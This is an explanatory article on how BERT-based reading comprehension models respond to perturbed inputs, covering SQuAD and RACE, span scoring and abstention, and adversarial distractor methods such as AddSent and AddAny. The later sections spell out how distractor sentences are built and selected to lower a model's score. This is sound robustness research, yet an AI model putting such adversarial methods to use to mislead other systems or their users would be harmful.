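# How robust BERT-based reading comprehension is to changed inputs, and what this shows about pretrained language models

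## Reading tests, BERT and perturbed inputs

A reading comprehension test gives a model a passage and a question about it, and scores the model's answer. BERT, a language model that Google researchers released in 2018, and several close relatives soon matched or passed human scores on the best-known tests. Other researchers found that modest changes to the passage, the question or the answer options could greatly lower such models' scores. Most of those experiments date from 2017 to 2023, and much larger models have since replaced the ones tested.

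One item in SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, pairs a short Wikipedia passage on the weather, which contains the phrase "falls under gravity", with the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The recorded answer is "gravity". Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, describe how a reader might reach this answer by finding the relevant part of the passage and working out that "under" refers to a cause here, not a place. A program could earn the same full marks more simply, by finding the sentence that shares the most words with the question and returning a noun from it.

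A high score alone doesn't show that a model has read the passage, because it measures how many answers are correct, not how the model reached them. Changing the test item can help reveal how. If we add the sentence "Fear causes share prices to fall" to the passage, a reader will still answer "gravity", while the word-matching program may well switch to "fear". A shortcut is a rule of this kind, which scores well on a dataset without the reading it was meant to test.

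### Three datasets

Rajpurkar and colleagues built SQuAD by paying crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlight each answer in the text. SQuAD 1.1, the version used in most of the experiments, tests span extraction, in which the model answers by marking a continuous stretch of the passage. The researchers told the workers to use their own words and disabled copy and paste, which should make word matching harder. In the researchers' own sample of 192 questions, every question differed somewhat in wording or syntax from the sentence that answered it. But *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) cites another team's sample, in which 39.8% of SQuAD questions needed only word matching.

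Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its passage, so a model can pick the likeliest-looking span without checking that the passage supports it. To address this, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, created SQuAD 2.0 by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions. Crowdworkers wrote these questions so that the passage would contain something of the type the question asks for. For example, one passage mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A model asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" should abstain, but the Bald Eagle Protection Act is a plausible wrong answer.

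RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. Its 27,933 passages and 97,687 questions come from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18, and each question has four written options, one of them correct. The options can use any words, so the answer need not appear in the passage. In one story, a girl hands a letter back to the mailman and says she can't afford the postage, but she has already read the news from signs on the envelope. The correct option is that she knew what the letter contained. A wrong option repeats her excuse about the money, and a program that matches words would probably choose it. Lai and colleagues classed 59.2% of RACE questions as needing some reasoning, compared with 20.5% for SQuAD.

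### Exact match and F1

For multiple-choice reading, plain accuracy will do. Span answers can be nearly right, so SQuAD has two scores, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 measures word overlap. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and

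F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Rajpurkar and colleagues mention people disagreeing over "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Suppose the longer phrase is the only reference and a model selects the shorter one. Without "the", the reference has four words and the model's answer has two, both in the reference. Precision is 2/2 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. Exact match is 0. If another crowdworker had marked the short phrase, the model would get full marks on both, because the scoring takes the best match among the references. The dataset's F1 is the average over all questions.

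F1 does not depend on which word is wrong. A model that answers "19 October 1521" when the reference is "19 October 1512" also gets 0.67, even though the date is wrong and the monsoon answer was fine.

Human scores depend on the same rules, and on how researchers collect them. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one crowdworker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references, which gave 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most of the human misses differed from the references only in nonessential words, as in the monsoon example. Later comparisons use 82.3% exact match and 91.2% F1. *NewsQA* (2016), using a different method, reports a human F1 of 80.7% on SQuAD. A claim that a model is "above human" on SQuAD 1.1 therefore depends on which human score it uses, and the reported F1 scores differ by about ten points. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018)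 took a majority vote over nearly five answers per question and got 86.9% exact match and 89.5% F1.

RACE also has two figures for human performance. Crowdworkers scored 73.3%. The 94.5% "ceiling" that later papers often quote is the share of questions that Lai and colleagues judged to be unambiguous and marked with the correct answer, not a score that any group of people achieved.

### How BERT works

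BERT is an encoder pretrained on plain text to represent each word using the words on both sides of it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) first split text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, so a rare word is split into several fragments. Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the smaller model). This vector is the sum of three vectors, which represent the token itself, its position, and which of two texts it belongs to. In a reading comprehension test, the two texts are the question and the passage.

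The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. In each layer, self-attention computes a new vector for each token from a weighted mixture of all the tokens' vectors. The weights depend on how well pairs of vectors match, by a measure that the network learns in training. After a few layers the vector for "under" in the weather passage can carry information from "falls" on its left, from "gravity" on its right, and from "causes" in the question.

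OpenAI's first GPT model, which came out shortly before BERT, represented each token using only the context to its left. Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of BERT for comparison, which reached 77.8% F1 on SQuAD 1.1, while an otherwise similar version with attention in both directions reached 87.9%. The context to the right therefore matters a great deal, at least for marking spans.

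Pretraining ran on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with two tasks that need no human labels. The main one is the prediction of masked words. A program picks 15% of the tokens at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% alone. The model has to recover the originals. If M is the set of picked positions, x the original text and x̃ the damaged one, training maximises

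Σ log P(xᵢ | x̃), summed over the positions i in M.

The replacements are mixed because the mask marker never appears in later use, and a model that had learned to predict words only at the marker would be of little help.

In next-sentence prediction, the second task, the model receives two stretches of text and predicts whether the second followed the first in the source, which it did half of the time. BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy, which suggests that the task was rather easy.

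BERT learns to answer questions from a passage during fine-tuning, since neither pretraining task involves this. Researchers add a small output layer that marks a span or scores an option, then train the whole network further on labelled examples of one test. For SQuAD 1.1, this takes only about 30 minutes on a single Google Cloud TPU. An ensemble of seven BERT models, also trained on another question-answering dataset, reached 87.4% exact match and 93.2% F1 on SQuAD 1.1, compared with 82.3% and 91.2% for humans. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT still trailed humans by about six points of F1.

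Four relatives followed within a year, each with a different change to pretraining:

- Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design but trained for longer on ten times as much text, drew new masks each time a text came round, and dropped next-sentence prediction.
- Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, made all layers share one set of parameters, shrank the token vectors, and replaced next-sentence prediction with telling whether two consecutive segments are in the right order.
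- Joshi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *SpanBERT*, masked runs of whole words and trained the model to predict each hidden token from the tokens just outside the run as well; they too dropped next-sentence prediction.
- Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, did without the mask marker: their model predicts tokens one after another in many random orders, so that over the whole of training each position gets context from both sides.

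Their test scores at the time, as these papers report them, were:

| Model | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | RACE, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 83.1% | 72.0% |
| SpanBERT | 88.7% | not reported |
| XLNet | 89.1% | 81.7% |
| RoBERTa | 89.8% | 83.2% |
| ALBERT | 92.2% | 89.4% |
| People | 89.5% | 73.3% (crowdworkers) |

The comparison isn't quite even, since XLNet used extra question-answering data for SQuAD 2.0 and RoBERTa did not. But RoBERTa scored 11 points higher than BERT on RACE with almost the same architecture, and Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been "significantly undertrained". A weakness in BERT may therefore come from its short training, so researchers have to repeat the experiment on similar models before they attribute the weakness to all of them.

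### Perturbations, and two opposite failures

A perturbation is a deliberate or natural change to the passage, question or options of a test item. The usual formal definition comes from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017), which added distractor sentences to SQuAD passages. For an item with passage p, question q and correct answer a, a perturbation is a function A that turns the triple (p, q, a) into a new triple (p′, q′, a′). The function may leave parts of the triple unchanged, and it may depend on the model f under test. For multiple-choice reading, the options can count as part of q.

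Let D be the test set, with |D| items, and let v be the score of a single answer, such as its F1. Ordinary accuracy is then

Acc(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(a, f(p, q)),

and accuracy under perturbation is

Adv(f) = (1/|D|) × Σ v(a′, f(p′, q′)),

where both sums run over all items in D. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, measure robustness by the difference, Δ = Acc(f) − Adv(f). A smaller Δ means a more robust model.

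Models can fail under perturbation in two opposite ways. Oversensitivity is changing the answer when the correct answer has stayed the same. An example from *DuReader_robust*, a Chinese dataset (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses a passage in which opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. Asked "Which is more expensive, clear amber or opaque amber?", a BERT model correctly answered "opaque amber". Asked "Which has the higher price, opaque amber or clear amber?", it answered "clear amber". The second question changes both the wording and the order of the two ambers, and the model chose the one named last both times. The change in order alone may have caused the error, but a single example can't show this.

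Undersensitivity is the reverse: the input changes in a meaningful way, but the model's prediction stays the same when it should not (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, 2020). *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) gives an example with the question "Which city in America is the largest in 1790s?" When "America" is replaced with "Canada", the passage no longer contains an answer, but the model still returns the same city.

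*Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) reports tests that changed the passage instead of the question. Small modifications, such as "almost" or "didn't", altered the passage's meaning and with it the right answer. When models got the unmodified and control versions right but the modified version wrong, 82% of their wrong answers were the answer that was right for the unmodified passage.

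Distractor sentences are hard to classify. They change the model's answer but not the correct answer, which looks like oversensitivity. Jia and Liang instead attribute the error to overstability, their word for undersensitivity, because they think the model's answer changes when it misses a difference between two texts. Their example is the pair "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". A model that treats these sentences as alike will accept the second as an answer to a question about Tesla.

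Training a model to ignore changes in wording might also make it ignore changes in meaning, so a fair test of a fix has to check for both oversensitivity and undersensitivity. For example, a model that gave the same answer to every question about a passage would never be oversensitive, but it would be as undersensitive as possible.

### Why people have to check the changed items

Jia and Liang set two conditions for a perturbation. The new item should be close to the old one, and it should be valid, meaning that a person given p′ and q′ would judge a′ to be correct. Validity is easy to ensure in image recognition, since a little noise in the pixels doesn't turn a picture of a cat into a picture of something else. In text, changing one word can change the correct answer. If the weather question becomes "What causes precipitation to form?", "gravity" is wrong, because the passage explains that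 precipitation forms when droplets collide and merge. A researcher who kept "gravity" as the recorded answer would mark a model's correct answer as wrong.

Even careful human work leaves some of these errors. Rajpurkar and colleagues (2018) inspected 100 of the "unanswerable" questions in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7% had an answer. Automatic rewording is likely to introduce more of them, so Tang and colleagues had crowdworkers remove false paraphrases before testing any model.

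Having people take the altered test also helps, since an item can be valid and still harder. On the ordinary test set of DuReader_robust, people scored 89.75% F1 and BERT 80.85%. On the altered and unfamiliar items, people scored 86.43% and BERT 53.86%. People lost only about 3 points, so the items were still understandable, but BERT lost 27. Some of BERT's loss has little to do with perturbation, though, because this set also includes school mathematics, chemistry and financial reports, which were rare or absent in training.

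### How to count a drop

Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 70% to 40%. The drop is 30 percentage points, or 43% of the original score (30/70). Because random guessing would score 25% on average, the model's margin above chance falls from 45 points to 15, a loss of two thirds. If S is the score before, S′ the score after and c the chance score, the three measures are S − S′, (S − S′)/S and (S − S′)/(S − c). A headline figure could be any of the three, and "a fall of 30%" from 70% could mean a drop to 40% or to 49%.

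The score expected from guessing differs from test to test. Lai and colleagues compared a simple word-matching program across datasets. It got 32.2% on RACE, where guessing earns 24.9%, and 19.6% on one part of a children's-book test with ten options, where guessing earns 10.2%. Its raw score was higher on RACE, but relative to chance it did far better on the children's-book test, where it nearly doubled the guessing rate. A model can also score below chance if a perturbation makes one wrong option very attractive.

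Random guessing gets only 4.3% F1 on SQuAD's original test set, because a random span is almost never right. On SQuAD 2.0, however, a program that always abstains gets 48.9% F1, because abstaining on an unanswerable question earns full marks. BERT's 83.1% is only about 34 points above that. If a perturbation lowered BERT's score to 60%, it would lose 23 points, about two thirds of its lead over the program that always abstains.

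Which of two models appears more robust can depend on how the drop in score is measured. Tran and colleagues added distractor sentences to answerable questions and compared BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1 with BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. The SQuAD 1.1 model fell from 88.4% to 63.8% F1, and the SQuAD 2.0 model from 78.4% to 55.2%. The SQuAD 2.0 model lost slightly fewer points (23.2 against 24.6) but a slightly larger share of its original score (30% against 28%). Neither measure shows that it scored lower than the SQuAD 1.1 model both before and after the distractors were added, so any report of a drop should include the scores before and after.

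A difference between two averages also doesn't show how individual answers changed, since some may go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore counted how often a reworded question drew a different answer from the original. The share was 22.7% for BERT, 19.9% for ERNIE (a related Chinese model) and 16.4% for RoBERTa. This measures consistency, not correctness, because a model that repeats the same mistake counts as consistent. RoBERTa changed its answers least often, but ERNIE had the higher exact-match score on the same questions, 58.1% to 55.2%. The comparison is also biased because half of these questions were included for having changed the answer of a model using ERNIE or RoBERTa, while BERT was not used in the selection.

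Some perturbation tests try several versions of an item on the model and keep the one on which it does worst. This selection can enlarge the drop in score even when the items are fair. If a model fails on any given version 10% of the time, independently, it fails on at least one of five versions 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), even though none of the five is especially hard. Jia and Liang point out that the same thing happens with people, because when five groups of crowdworkers answer the same item, there is a good chance that one group will get it wrong. A model's worst-of-five score is best compared with a worst-of-five score for people, or with the model's own score on one version drawn at random.

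## How BERT marks an answer or picks an option

The smaller BERT model has about 110 million parameters. Fine-tuning it for span extraction adds only two vectors of 768 numbers each, and fine-tuning it for multiple-choice reading adds only one. These small output layers use the network's vectors to compute an answer, and the way they do so explains a good deal about how changing a passage or option can change the answer.

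### Scoring a span

BERT takes the question and the passage as input in a single sequence. The sequence starts with a special classification token, which Devlin and colleagues call CLS, followed by the question, a separator token, the passage and another separator. Self-attention runs over the whole sequence, so the vector for each passage token depends on the question as well as the surrounding text. The last layer produces a final vector Tᵢ for each token i.

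The two new vectors are a start vector S and an end vector E. Once fine-tuning has set their values, they are the same for every question, so anything specific to a question has to reach the answer through Tᵢ. The start score of token i is the dot product S·Tᵢ, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

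P_start(i) = exp(S·Tᵢ) / Σ exp(S·Tₖ),

where the sum runs over every token k in the passage. The end probability uses E in place of S.

Suppose the weather passage had only four tokens, "that falls under gravity", with invented start scores of 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 1.2, 1.1 and 20.1, which add up to 25.1, so "gravity" gets a start probability of 20.1/25.1, or about 0.80. Adding the token "fear" with a score of 3.4, whose exponential is about 30.0, raises the total to 55.1. "Fear" then has a probability of about 0.54, and "gravity" falls to about 0.36, although its own score is still 3.0. Because the softmax divides each token's exponential by the total for the whole passage, a single new word with a higher score is enough to displace the right answer.

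In a real model, adding a sentence would also change the existing scores, because the added tokens take part in self-attention and so alter the vectors of all the others. The added sentence can therefore cause an error either by containing a high-scoring wrong answer or by lowering the score of the correct one.

Extra tokens with low scores can greatly reduce the top token's probability, but they don't change which token BERT picks. Another 300 tokens with a score of 0 would cut the original 0.80 to about 0.06, but "gravity" would still be the most likely start. The top token's probability is therefore a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

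To choose an answer, the model adds the two scores for each possible span. A span from token i to token j scores

S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, with j ≥ i,

and the highest-scoring span wins. The condition on j rules out spans that end before they start.

In training, the loss for a question whose answer runs from token s to token e is

L = −log P_start(s) − log P_end(e).

In the four-token example, the start part of this loss is 0.22, and adding "fear" raises it to 1.01. Each training step raises the correct token's score and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. It would lower the score of "fear", at 0.54, a lot and that of "under", at 0.02, hardly at all. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to distinguish the answer from the wrong tokens that score high in the training passages. SQuAD 1.1 passages are ordinary Wikipedia paragraphs, with no sentences added to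 resemble the questions.

### When the start and end do not match

Because the model scores starts and ends separately, it can join the start of one answer to the end of another. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) gives an example in which the question asks for the name of the atom bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The passage mentions "little boy" and, a sentence later, "fat man", the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. BERT's top answer, at 33.3%, began at "little" and ended at "man". The correct "little boy" came second with 32.2%, and "fat man" third with 23.5%. The usual safeguard, a 30-token limit on answer length, would not exclude the top answer, which has only about 20 tokens.

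No person would give that answer, but it earns an F1 of about 0.24 because it contains both words of the reference. A model that chose "fat man" would score 0, so the scoring rule slightly favours this kind of hedge.

Fajcik and colleagues also trained BERT to score each pair of start and end together. Averaged over ten training runs, exact match on SQuAD 1.1 rose from 81.3% to 81.8%, while F1 fell from 88.7% to 88.5%. Among 200 questions on which the two versions differed, they found 10 where the ordinary version, which scores start and end separately, had marked a span containing several possible answers. This error is therefore rare, at least on unaltered passages. XLNet and ALBERT instead predict the end given the start, but in the same experiments this did no better than separate scoring in most cases.

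### Declining to answer

The span layer always returns something, since its probabilities have to add up to 1 across the passage. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, so Devlin and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to point. In training they treated the CLS token as the answer to every unanswerable question, which puts CLS into the same competition as the words of the passage. If C is its final vector, the no-answer score is

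s_null = S·C + E·C,

and the score of the best span is

s_best = max (S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ), over all i and j with j ≥ i.

The model gives an answer only if

s_best > s_null + τ.

The researchers choose the threshold τ that maximises F1 on the development set, which is labelled data kept out of training for such decisions. If the best span scores 5.2 and the no-answer score is 4.5, the model answers when τ = 0 and abstains when τ = 1.

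The gap between the two scores equals the log-odds of the span against no answer, because their probabilities have the same softmax denominators, which cancel (Alberti, Lee and Collins, 2019, *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*). In the example the gap is 0.7, so the model gives the span about twice the probability of no answer (e^0.7 ≈ 2.0).

The same threshold, τ, applies to the whole dataset, and its best value depends on what share of the questions have answers. Half of the development questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer. A lower τ would be better for a set of questions that nearly all have answers.

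The overall F1 also combines two different abilities: finding answers and recognizing when there are none. A copy of the larger BERT on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has an overall F1 of 81.6% on the development set, close to the 81.9% that Devlin and colleagues reported. Its F1 is 79.6% on the answerable questions and 83.5% on the unanswerable ones. Two models with the same overall F1 could differ a lot in how readily they abstain, and a perturbation that made a model abstain more often would raise its F1 on unanswerable questions and lower it on answerable ones.

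### Passages that do not fit

BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and researchers often use fewer to save memory. For span extraction, the standard way to handle a longer passage is to cut it into overlapping windows and put the question in front of each. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (Sen and Saffari, 2020) uses sequences of 384 tokens, with windows that start 128 tokens apart. A 12-token question and three special tokens leave room for 369 tokens of the passage. A 600-token passage then needs three windows, covering tokens 1 to 369, 129 to 497 and 257 to 600. An answer at token 300 appears in all three windows, while one at token 580 appears only in the last.

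SQuAD passages average about 120 words by Sen and Saffari's count, so most fit into one window. NewsQA articles average 709 words, and the documents in TriviaQA, a set of questions from trivia websites, average 746.

Splitting a long page into windows leaves many windows without an answer. Alberti and colleagues worked with Natural Questions, which pairs Google searches with entire Wikipedia pages, and cut each page into 30 windows on average. About 98% of the windows contained no answer. In training, they made CLS the target for windows without an answer and kept only one in fifty of them, so that roughly half of the training windows had an answer. At test time, they ranked all the spans from a page by the span's score minus its window's no-answer score. Each window has its own softmax, so raw scores from different windows may not be comparable.

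BERT processes each window independently, so if a window says "she resigned in May" and the only sentence that names her lies outside it, the model cannot connect the two. *Recurrent Chunking Mechanisms for Long-Text Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that placing the windows closer together did not always raise the larger BERT's score, and sometimes lowered it on the dataset QuAC. Closer windows during training made results worse, possibly because long documents then supply more of the training examples than short ones do.

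### Picking an option

Devlin and colleagues also tested BERT on multiple-choice questions from SWAG, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a sentence from four options. Other researchers applied the design to RACE. A program builds one sequence per option, containing the passage, the question and that option, and BERT processes the four sequences separately. *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading* (2021) gives a typical order: CLS, passage, separator, question and option, separator.

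Each sequence yields its own CLS vector, so there are four of them, C₁ to C₄. A learned vector w turns each into a score, and a softmax compares the scores:

P(k) = exp(w·Cₖ) / Σ exp(w·Cₘ), summed over the four options m.

The loss is −log P(k) for the correct option k. Unlike in SQuAD 2.0, the CLS vector must represent how well one option fits the passage and question, and the model cannot abstain.

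Take the story of the girl who handed back her letter, again with invented scores. Suppose the correct option (she knew what the letter contained) scores 2.0, her excuse about the money scores 1.4, and the other two wrong options score 0.3 and −0.5. The correct option gets a probability of 0.55. If a researcher replaces the weakest wrong option with a more tempting one that scores 2.5, the new option gets a probability of 0.49 and the correct one drops to 0.30.

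The correct option scores exactly 2.0 in both cases because its sequence hasn't changed. Replacing a wrong option is therefore a cleaner experiment than adding a sentence to a passage, which can change every score at once. If the model switches to a new wrong option, it can only be because that option outscored the correct one.

Using a separate sequence for each option also means that BERT never processes two options together. It has to score an option such as "both A and B" without the text of either A or B. Some researchers therefore added layers that compare the options. *Dual Co-Matching Network for Multi-choice Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) reports that one such system, the Option Comparison Network, reached 73.5% on RACE, against 72.0% for plain BERT. The gain is small, and some of it may come from combining several models, since the BERT figure is for a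 single model.

For RACE, researchers commonly cut long passages short instead of using windows. *Symmetric Regularization based BERT for Pair-wise Semantic Reasoning* (2019) allows 40 tokens for the question, 432 for the passage and 40 for the option. Lai and colleagues report that RACE passages average 322 words, and those from high-school exams 353. Since BERT splits rare words into several tokens, a high-school passage only somewhat longer than average may exceed the 432-token limit. A 500-word passage would lose at least 68 words.

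If the lost words contain the evidence, the model has to pick an option without it, and it will still be right a quarter of the time by chance. Truncation can also make a perturbation test hard to interpret. Inserting two sentences into a passage near the length limit cuts the same amount of text from the end, so either change could cause a drop in accuracy.

### The scores in 2018 and 2019

The table gives test scores on SQuAD. Devlin and colleagues reported the first three rows and the human scores. The scores for earlier systems are from the public leaderboard as of December 2018. The SpanBERT row comes from Joshi and colleagues.

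| System | SQuAD 1.1, exact match | SQuAD 1.1, F1 | SQuAD 2.0, exact match | SQuAD 2.0, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier system | 86.0% | 91.7% | 74.8% | 78.0% |
| BERT (large), one model | 85.1% | 91.8% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| BERT (large), seven models | 87.4% | 93.2% | not reported | not reported |
| SpanBERT | 88.8% | 94.6% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| People | 82.3% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 89.5% |

Before BERT, the best system on SQuAD 1.1 combined several models and beat the human score by half a point of F1. BERT also beat the human score, but with a single network and almost no components built for the task. Its larger gain came on SQuAD 2.0, where it cut the gap to human performance from 11.5 points of F1 to 6.4.

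Model size matters more on SQuAD 2.0, the harder test. On the SQuAD 1.1 development set, the smaller BERT trailed the larger one by 2.4 points of F1 (88.5% against 90.9%). On the SQuAD 2.0 development set, the gap was about five points, comparing the 76.7% that Fajcik and colleagues got from the smaller model with the 81.9% that Devlin and colleagues got from the larger. Many robustness experiments use the smaller model, so their starting scores are lower than BERT's best-known scores.

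SpanBERT has the same output layer as BERT, so its higher scores must come from pretraining. Joshi and colleagues separated the causes by retraining BERT themselves. Google's version scored 83.3% F1 on SQuAD 2.0, and theirs, with better data handling and optimisation, scored 85.9%. Training on single long stretches of text instead of pairs raised this to 86.6%, and masking whole spans, together with the extra prediction task that goes with it, added another 2.1 points. About three fifths of the improvement therefore came from changes unrelated to spans. RoBERTa and ALBERT later passed the human F1 on SQuAD 2.0 in 2019.

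On RACE the jump was larger. The table combines results from Lai and colleagues with those that Zhang and colleagues collected.

| System | All questions | High school | Middle school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73.3% | 69.4% | 85.1% |
| BERT (large) | 72.0% | 70.1% | 76.6% |
| BERT (base) | 65.0% | 62.3% | 71.1% |
| GPT | 59.0% | 57.4% | 62.9% |
| Gated-Attention Reader (2017) | 44.1% | 44.2% | 43.7% |

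The larger BERT was slightly better than the crowdworkers on the high-school questions and much worse on the easier ones. This would be strange if the crowdworkers' score measured how well people can read. Lai and colleagues' explanation is that they could not make sure everyone worked carefully through the long high-school passages. A model that beats this score is therefore at "human level" only in a weak sense.

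In Zhang and colleagues' results table, their single model, built on BERT, scores 72.3% on the full dataset, a point below the crowdworkers, although they write that it was the first to outperform them. Only their combination of several models scored higher than the crowdworkers, at 74.1%. Within the year, XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT also outperformed the crowdworkers, with scores between 81.7% and 89.4%.

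Smaller encoders improved as well. *MPNet* (2020) describes a model the size of the smaller BERT that scored 76.1% on RACE, 11 points above BERT. A version pretrained on about as much text as BERT scored 70.4%, so roughly half of the gain came from more data.

Published scores for the same encoder also vary with the fine-tuning. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned four encoders on RACE and, before perturbing the test set, got 68.5% for BERT, 79.9% for XLNet, 83.7% for RoBERTa and 86.0% for ALBERT. The BERT and ALBERT scores are each more than three points lower than those above, so a drop under perturbation only makes sense when measured from the same team's starting score.

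Flawed questions also limit what these scores mean. Zyrianova, Kalpakchi and Boye (2023) checked RACE items against basic requirements for reading comprehension questions in *EMBRACE* and found that a considerable number failed them. A model can gain or lose marks on such items for reasons unrelated to reading.

### What neither layer checks

Both output layers are trained to make the right choice, however the network arrives at it. The loss for "gravity" is the same whether its high score comes from the causal sense of "under" or only from its being a noun close to "falls". Neither loss includes a term for evidence, so the model doesn't have to mark a supporting sentence.

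The no-answer score in SQuAD 2.0 comes closest to checking whether the passage supports an answer, since it lets the model reject a span that only looks likely. But this score is also learned, and it can depend on surface features of the text just as the span scores can. In multiple-choice reading, the model isn't even limited to words from the passage. It could ignore the passage and rank the four options by how plausible they sound.

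Sen and Saffari tested how well a model could answer without a question. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT normally on five span-extraction datasets, then deleted every word of the questions in the test data. F1 fell from 75.6% to 49.5% on SQuAD 2.0, from 58.7% to 30.4% on TriviaQA and from 73.5% to 32.7% on Natural Questions. The SQuAD result is the least informative, because a program that always abstained would get about 50% on the same data. The other datasets also include unanswerable questions, so abstaining may account for part of the remaining F1 on those too.

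The researchers also tried keeping only the first word of each question. On Natural Questions, the model then scored 50.3%, about two thirds of its score with the full question. A first word such as "who" or "when" narrows the answer to a person or a date, and if the passage contains only one date, the span layer can mark it without the rest of the question.

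## Distracting sentences added to the passage

The span layer picks the highest-scoring stretch of text, so researchers can test it by adding a sentence that looks like it answers the question but doesn't. Jia and Liang did this to SQuAD 1.1 in 2017, a year before BERT, and others later tested pretrained encoders with their sentences or automatic imitations of them.

### Building a distractor sentence

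The method adds one sentence to the end of the passage and leaves the question and the recorded answer unchanged. The example below uses the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program alters the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. It swaps names and numbers for a close neighbour in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie near each other. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
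2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, such as people and dates, and wrote one fake answer for each. For this question it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 hand-written grammar rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence separately, and three others throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

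The first step keeps the recorded answer correct, since a claim about NBC's foreign distribution can't answer a question about ABC's domestic distribution. If the program finds no word to change, or the crowdworkers reject every version, the item stays unchanged. Scores "under attack" include these items, so they slightly understate the effect of a distractor.

Jia and Liang put the distracting sentence last because readers expect a first sentence to announce the topic, and a sentence added in the middle could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. But because the position is fixed, a model retrained on such passages can learn to skip the last sentence.

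### AddSent, AddOneSent, AddAny and AddCommon

The four steps yield up to five approved sentences per question. AddSent tries all of them on the model being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. AddOneSent picks one at random without running the model, so every model gets the same sentence.

AddAny does not require the added text to be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the one that gives the lowest expected F1, calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. This can take thousands of queries per question, and the result is gibberish full of words from the question. AddCommon runs the same search but tries only common words.

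Jia and Liang ran all four on two models, Match-LSTM and BiDAF, each in a single and a combined version. Both models use LSTMs, networks that process text one word at a time. The table gives the average F1 of the four systems.

| Method | Added text | Selection | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 75.7% |
| AddOneSent | corrected sentence | random | 43.4% |
| AddSent | corrected sentence | worst of up to five for the model | 31.3% |
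| AddCommon | ten common words | search against the model | 46.1% |
| AddAny | ten common or question words | search against the model | 6.7% |

AddAny lowered scores the most, but its strings least resemble the text of real documents. AddOneSent is the most useful for comparing models because it doesn't search for a particular model's weak points.

### Sixteen models and a group of people

Jia and Liang ran AddSent on twelve more published systems to check that the problem wasn't limited to two designs, using 1,000 questions from the development set. Average F1 over all sixteen systems fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Under AddOneSent the average was 46.6%, so about 29 of the 39 lost points came from adding any approved sentence, and the other ten from choosing the one that lowered the score most. The most robust system, a version of Mnemonic Reader, still fell from 78.5% to 46.6%.

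Three crowdworkers answered each of the same items, and their majority vote was scored. They scored 92.6% on the original passages, 79.5% under AddSent and 89.2% under AddOneSent. AddOneSent gives the fairer comparison because it uses a random distractor, while the AddSent figure is a worst-of-five score. Under AddOneSent, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29.

When one of the four main systems answered a question correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people the share was 27.3%, so most human errors had nothing to do with the added sentence.

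Jia and Liang also checked the added sentences in 100 of BiDAF's failures. Only one could pass for an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had minor grammatical errors, as in "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." A person may dismiss a sentence like this because it is absurd or out of place, without comparing it closely with the question, so part of the human advantage may come from general knowledge rather than careful reading.

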